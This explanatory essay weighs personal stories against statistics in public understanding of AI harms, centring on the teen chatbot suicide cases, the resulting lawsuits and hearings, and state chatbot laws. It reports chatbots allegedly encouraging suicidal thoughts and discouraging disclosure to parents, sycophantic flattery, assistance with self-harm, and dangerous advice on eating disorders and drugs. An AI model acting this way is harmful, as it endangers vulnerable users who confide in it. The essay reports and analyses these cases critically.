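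Whether a harm gets into the news also depends on whether someone affected can tell a story about it. A person defrauded with a cloned voice knows what happened and when, but someone who pays slightly more for insurance because of a biased score has no event to describe. An editor could therefore choose only true and well-explained stories and still leave readers with a distorted view of AI's harms as a whole. An experiment that tests one story at a time can't detect this distortion, because it results from leaving other harms out of the coverage.

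Stories aren't the only reason people miss such harms. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners by an American non-profit that studies public communication, describes how people think about AI before anyone tries to persuade them. They see it mainly as a consumer product, and when they consider its effects on society, they think about who can afford it. Many don't realise that some of the most serious harms come from systems that score people or predict their behaviour to inform public decisions, such as where to send police or which families to investigate.

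People also tend to see AI as an objective tool, so when it causes harm they blame "bad actors" who misuse it. If that is right, many readers will look for a guilty individual even without a personal story. Statistics that don't explain how the software works may not change this.

The FrameWorks Institute ran three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 Americans from a panel that anyone could join, and published its methods in May 2026. It tested 32 short messages against control groups that read nothing. One message explained that AI "echoes" society's biases, and another added that it echoes the interests of powerful people. Belief that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5% with the version about power and by 1.75% with a version about bias alone. Most of the other effects in the published charts were between 3% and 7%.

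These changes are small, and the institute made many comparisons without mentioning any correction for chance results. It also asked about support for regulation and how much AI would matter to people's votes, but the charts supporting its advice show only changes in beliefs about AI. The experiments ended four months after ChatGPT launched, so people may well think differently now.

There is less evidence for the institute's advice to use concrete examples. The institute tried examples from policing, child welfare and health care in six focus groups with 36 people in total, but not in the experiments. The examples described groups of people, such as parents with disabilities, and named no individual victim, so the research didn't test whether personal stories make people misjudge how common a harm is, blame the wrong person or overlook other harms.

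The guide's health care example also shows how a simple account of a system can go wrong. In it, insurers' software treats low past spending as a sign of high risk, and Black patients lose out because they have spent less. In the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019, low spending led to lower risk scores. The software used predicted costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so they got lower scores and were less likely to get extra care. Readers of the guide would learn that the software was unfair but misunderstand why.

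The guide also treats the fear that AI could take over as a misconception. It recommends telling people that AI isn't conscious, which seemed to reassure some interviewees. But many AI researchers take loss of control seriously, and their arguments don't depend on AI being conscious. A campaigner who followed this advice could help people notice biased scoring systems but also give them a poor reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI.

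### What one case can prove

The best defence of personal stories is that they can expose a harm before anyone has counted it. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its faulty Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Many of the accused believed they were the only ones with the problem, and no official statistics showed a pattern. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them. In 2024, a few months after a television drama about the scandal, Parliament passed a law clearing hundreds of people. Although Horizon wasn't AI, it caused the kind of harm that critics say stories hide, since the harm came from a system and each victim could see only their own case.

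By contrast, Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health software by comparing the records of thousands of patients. A patient who is never offered extra care has no reason to suspect that a score was responsible. Stories and statistics can each reveal harms that the other would miss, so a rule against using stories would also leave people less informed.

How much a case can show depends on how someone found it. Suppose nobody knows whether the housing software wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, which would be 100,000 people, or 0.01%, which would be 500. A reporter who advertises for victims will probably find one in either case, so the resulting story is almost no evidence of which rate is correct. If the reporter instead checks 100 applications at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong rejection is about 87% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower one. Finding a victim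 that way would be strong evidence for the higher rate. The finished article could describe the same victim either way, so readers need to know how the reporter found her.

A single case can also be enough to identify a faulty design. An official who misreads a form may have made only one mistake, but software with a bad rule repeats its mistake for everyone the rule covers. If it rejects a woman because her two documents spell her name differently, it will probably reject other people for the same reason. An investigator who finds the rule can count how many applications it affected. One case is weaker evidence about a chatbot, which may give different answers to the same question.

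Statistics can mislead too. In the housing example, suppose that 500,000 of the applicants have a disability and the software wrongly rejects 8% of them, or 40,000 people. The other 60,000 people wrongly rejected are among the remaining 4.5 million applicants, a rate of 1.3%. The overall figure of 2% is accurate, but it doesn't show that disabled applicants are six times as likely as others to be wrongly rejected. A story about one of them could lead a reader to ask whether the software rejects disabled applicants more often.

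Campaigns can choose figures as selectively as they choose victims. Besides the two stories, the Danish researchers wrote two articles that relied on statistics. In one, a consultant estimated that a 10% cut in benefits would move about 25% of recipients into work. In the other, a consultant estimated that the same cut would push about 25% more recipients into poverty. Both estimates could be true, but a reader who saw only one would have a one-sided view of the policy.

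Neither a story nor an error rate shows whether the alternative would be better. If officials used to wrongly reject 3% of housing applicants, returning the decisions to them would harm 50,000 more people than keeping the software. A campaign that features someone the software rejected should therefore be able to say what it wants instead and how many mistakes to expect from it.

### Do these errors occur with AI?

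None of the experiments on AI messages described so far measured any of these errors. Tabi Ward's comparison of victims' stories with statistics came closest, but it measured how concerned readers were, not how common they thought the harms were or whom they blamed. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't generally lower concern about immediate harms, which suggests that people can read about one danger without dismissing another. But the headlines weren't personal stories, and the researchers asked about the other harms directly. Someone might rate biased scoring as serious when asked about it but never have thought of it otherwise.

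Critics who say that stories about AI victims mislead the public are relying on research about other subjects, such as carjackings, farms and obesity. Their case is strongest on how common a harm is, because individual examples have distorted people's estimates on several unrelated subjects, and few people know how often AI harms occur, which might correct a false impression. It is harder to predict whom people will blame. Viewers in Iyengar's research could hold poor people or society responsible for poverty, but a reader of a story about AI can blame the user, the organisation that used the software, the company that made it or the machine itself. Someone who blames the machine doesn't blame the victim, but may still not see that people chose how to build and use it.

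Campaigners can't claim their stories are harmless either, since they haven't checked. They could check cheaply by adding a few questions to the message tests they already run. After reading a story, people could estimate how many in every 1,000 users suffer the same harm, say who should have prevented it, and list any other ways AI might harm someone. Only the first question needs a known base rate, so the test would work best with a harm whose frequency has already been measured.

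## What have the stories of families harmed by chatbots changed?

Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, and their parents' accounts are now the best-known personal stories about harm from AI. The stories helped bring about a Senate hearing, new safeguards and a series of state laws, though officials had begun to act on chatbots before Raine's parents went to court. The stories can't show how often chatbots harm people, or whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide overall.

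### Two lawsuits and a Senate hearing

Setzer was 14 when he died in 2024. He had become romantically attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming that his conversations with the chatbot led to his death. The defence argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* reports that Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech.

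Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents later found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI called the death "tragic" in its court filing but denied responsibility, according to Northeastern Global News (*For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*).

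The Raines' lawsuit also concerns how OpenAI designed its product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and ease of access to emergency services.

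On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Raine's father Matthew and a third parent, appearing as Jane Doe, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls it lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Matthew Raine accused ChatGPT of "coaching" his son towards suicide for months. He told senators that his son had started using it for homework and that it had become his closest confidant. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would prioritise the safety of minors (Chatterjee, *As more teens use AI chatbots, parents and lawmakers sound the alarm*).

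No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The television station KION reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases and that the terms were not immediately available. The Raines' lawsuit is one of 12 that a San Francisco court is handling together (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

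Companies changed their products over the same period. OpenAI now estimates users' ages from their behaviour, gives those it judges to be under 18 a restricted version, and lets parents link their accounts to their children's. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, describes these changes and the laws that followed. It counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which governors had signed 16 by the end of July.

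### How much did the stories cause?

Some officials cited the families directly. Two days after the hearing, its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap in letters that referred to the parents' testimony, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The next month, Hawley and others introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots (those that simulate friendship, romance or emotional support) for anyone under 18. The Raines, Garcia and another mother urged Senate leaders to adopt tough protections just before a committee considered the bill, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senators Push Crackdown On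 AI Chatbots* reported. But by August, Congress had not passed any law on chatbots.

The stories reached state lawmakers too. Freethink says Setzer's case inspired SB 243, California's 2025 chatbot law. The introduction to the Virginia report lists seven news headlines, six of which refer to suicide.

But the official response began before the Raines sued on 26 August 2025. Forty-four state attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before. Their letter cited earlier deaths and psychiatric crises, so Garcia's story may have influenced it. Texas also began an investigation that month, but into whether companies had marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

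Lawmakers had evidence that didn't depend on any family's story. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, had testers pose as 14-year-olds on Meta's chatbots. Even when the testers clearly mentioned self-harm or suicide, the chatbots gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. Torney (2025) presented these tests at the same hearing in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, along with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. A Pew survey found that only 64% of American teenagers use chatbots of any kind, so the two surveys must have asked about different things. Either way, a product that most teenagers use would probably have attracted regulators eventually.

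Earlier campaigns about social media also helped these families. Garcia's lawyer, from the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented the plaintiffs in all five settled cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, with claims that often resemble those the states had just settled with Meta. The parents of chatbot users could therefore draw on lawyers, legal arguments and sympathetic politicians that people campaigning about software used in hiring or benefits may not have had.

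The laws concentrate on children partly because a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says several states focused on minors for that reason.

The families' clearest influence was on timing. OpenAI made safety announcements on the day of the lawsuit and on the day of the hearing, which a gradual rise in teenage use wouldn't explain. But the company may already have been doing some of the work, and the publicity may only have made it announce that work sooner. Nobody can say how many of the 100 bills would have been introduced without the two deaths.

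### How many cases, among how many users?

The known cases are few compared with the number of users. A study of news coverage found 36 cases of psychiatric crisis, and the *New York Times* documented more than 50. The Conversation's *Just how bad are generative AI chatbots for our mental health?* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 987 million chatbot users. Dividing cases by users would not give the risk, because the counts include only cases that reporters found.

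Many people seek emotional support from chatbots. RAND's *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of about 1,000 young Americans. About 13% had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and the share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. JCOTS puts the total at about 5.4 million people. Pew reports that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

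Around 90% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. This is a reason to be careful about banning chatbots, but the figure only measures satisfaction. A chatbot that flatters people may please them without improving their mental health, and McBain says nobody knows whether the advice reduces depression or anxiety.

Company figures on crises are harder to use. McBain, giving a rough figure from memory, says OpenAI found signs of a mental health emergency in "something like 0.01%" of conversations. That figure covers only immediate emergencies, and it is a share of conversations rather than people. If a service handled a billion conversations a week, 0.01% would be 100,000, but they might come from far fewer people.

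### Why a count of deaths can't show the effect

Suppose five million young people ask chatbots for emotional support, and 500 of them die by suicide in a year. Without chatbots, the number might have been 400, meaning chatbots raised the risk, or 600, meaning they lowered it. In either case, reporters could find bereaved parents and disturbing conversations.

Chatbots could contribute to 50 deaths and prevent 150, so an accurate story about one of the 50 would be compatible with chatbots saving lives overall. The people saved would rarely make the news, since few could know that they would otherwise have died. Chatbot companies would still have good reason to prevent the 50 deaths, especially if they could do so without losing the benefit to others.

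Comparing users with non-users wouldn't settle the matter either. People in distress are probably more likely to ask a chatbot for help, so users could have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots did them no harm. McBain says about one in ten American teenagers has attempted suicide, and many of them get no professional care. A fair comparison needs users and non-users who were equally distressed before any of them used a chatbot.

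Early cases can still be a useful warning. The Conversation gives the example of thalidomide, which doctors linked to birth defects in individual babies before larger studies confirmed the danger. But thalidomide caused limb defects that were otherwise very rare, so a handful of cases was strong evidence. A few suicides among chatbot users are much weaker evidence, because suicide has many causes and was a leading cause of death among young people long before chatbots existed.

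### What reporters covered

News stories about people harmed by chatbots mostly cover the worst outcomes. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles that clearly described an outcome, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Several described people who became delusional or paranoid after long conversations with a chatbot. Articles about children reported a death more often (19 of 21) than articles about adults (17 of 35).

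These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The sample also misses the early coverage. Chung and colleagues searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, but the earliest they included is from the day of the Senate hearing, almost a year after the *New York Times* reported Setzer's death. They screened only the first 100 results of each search, which may have favoured recent stories.

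Lawsuits seem to affect which cases become known. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A complaint gives reporters names, dates and chat logs, while a family that doesn't sue may remain unknown. The articles usually drew their evidence from such logs, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records.

Most reporters chose their words carefully. "Alleged" was the most common way to describe the link between the chatbot and the harm, and only 5 of 61 articles said that AI "caused" it. But only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half said nothing about the person's history of mental illness. A reader could notice every "alleged" and still have no idea what else was happening in the person's life. (Only 18 of the articles included details of where to get help. In the United States,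 anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

Blaming an individual for a fault in the system is the least visible here of the three errors that critics attribute to personal stories. Most of the articles that discussed regulation called for more of it. However, 45 of 61 articles attributed the harm mainly to the AI's behaviour, and only 8 to the company or its design choices. Readers may therefore blame the machine, but Chung and colleagues studied only the articles, not what readers concluded or how common they thought such deaths were.

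### Is this a moral panic?

Freethink compares the reaction with earlier scares about music, games and television. In 1985, parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over a song they blamed for their son's suicide. Later lawsuits blamed the band Judas Priest, the online game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Such lawsuits generally failed, partly because the families couldn't show what had caused the deaths.

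Freethink also argues that the press and public misread Setzer's conversations. Many reports quoted one line that sounds like encouragement, but in the rest of that reply the chatbot told him not to even consider suicide. If Freethink is right, one of the most famous stories about AI gave many people a false idea of what the chatbot wrote. Other exchanges are more ambiguous, and because of the settlement, no jury will consider them.

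This criticism applies less well to Raine. The messages his father quoted to the Senate are much harder to read as attempts to discourage suicide, though senators heard only extracts and OpenAI denies responsibility. The comparison with music is also limited, because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot responds to what a particular person has just written and its developer can change how it responds to everyone.

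The essay is too confident in saying that social media doesn't harm young people's mental health. JCOTS calls the evidence unsettled and cites a 2019 review that found a small negative link in mostly weak studies. Freethink wants rigorous research on chatbots before governments act. JCOTS replies that waiting has risks too, and that companies in several industries have used scientific uncertainty to delay accountability.

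Whether the reaction is out of proportion depends on what each law does. Requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a helpline burdens most people very little, so a few credible cases may be enough to justify it. Banning companion chatbots for all minors needs stronger evidence, because it would also take the chatbots away from young people who find them helpful.

### Did the cases expose faults that affect everyone?

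Supporters of regulation say the deaths revealed faults in the products. In *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do*, Jarvis (2025) argues that the features that may drive one child to self-harm could affect many others' development in subtler ways.

One such fault involves long conversations. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account. Torney told senators that a growing conversation weakens the safeguards by pushing the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about their troubles would have the least protection. If this is how the safeguards fail, the fault could affect anyone who has a long conversation, and a single-question test would miss it.

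Another is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. JCOTS describes an experiment that assigned 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those who received uncritical affirmation were less satisfied with their real social lives afterwards. This supports the claim that chatbots harm ordinary users in subtler ways, but the experiment didn't measure suicide risk.

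JCOTS also cites a study of 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10%. The study included only people who reported harm, so the percentages don't apply to users in general, but they do show that the failures in the lawsuits were not unique.

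In their letter to the Senate, the parents said companies had designed their products "deliberately". Evidence that a design is harmful doesn't have to show that the company intended harm. A company that trains a chatbot to give answers people like could make it sycophantic without meaning to.

### Do the laws change the product?

State laws mostly put duties on companies, while the companies' own parental controls leave much of the work to families.

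| Measure | What it involves | Who has to act | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls | Linking a parent's account to a child's | Parents and the company | Children whose parents set it up |
| New York's 2025 law | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts | Companies | Users of AI companions |
| California's SB 243 | Steps to prevent suicide-related content; for minors, reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content | Companies | Users of companion chatbots |
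| GUARD Act (not law by August 2026) | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors | Companies | Mainly minors |
| JCOTS's proposals | Less flattery by default, an easy way to leave a chat, incident reports | Companies | Users of all chatbots |

Parents have to find and manage different controls on each product, and some told JCOTS's researchers, or groups the researchers interviewed, that certain features don't work well. In written answers to senators, Raine (*Questions for the Record*, 2025) cited a *Washington Post* columnist who got past ChatGPT's new parental controls within minutes.

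Laws that impose duties on chatbot companies don't necessarily change how the chatbots behave. Many of the state laws require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, report to officials and refer users to crisis services. A company could do all this and leave its chatbot as flattering as before. Some states also restrict manipulative features, but mainly for minors.

The focus on minors leaves out many of the people in the lawsuits. Of the five wrongful death cases that The Volokh Conspiracy lists from San Francisco, three concern adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Laws about "companion" products may not cover the chatbots people confide in. In a British survey of teenagers who used AI companions, 78% preferred ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. SB 243 also exempts some products, such as smart speakers and video games. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after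 the industry obtained changes to the bill.

The Northeastern University research is the strongest sign that attention to suicide has left other harms neglected. A year after the Raines sued, ChatGPT had better safeguards for suicide and self-harm. But the researchers easily got eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, to give dangerous advice about other conditions, such as eating disorders and drug use, even when the fictional user was a child. Companies may have fixed the problem that was in the news, or they may have sensibly started with the deadliest one.
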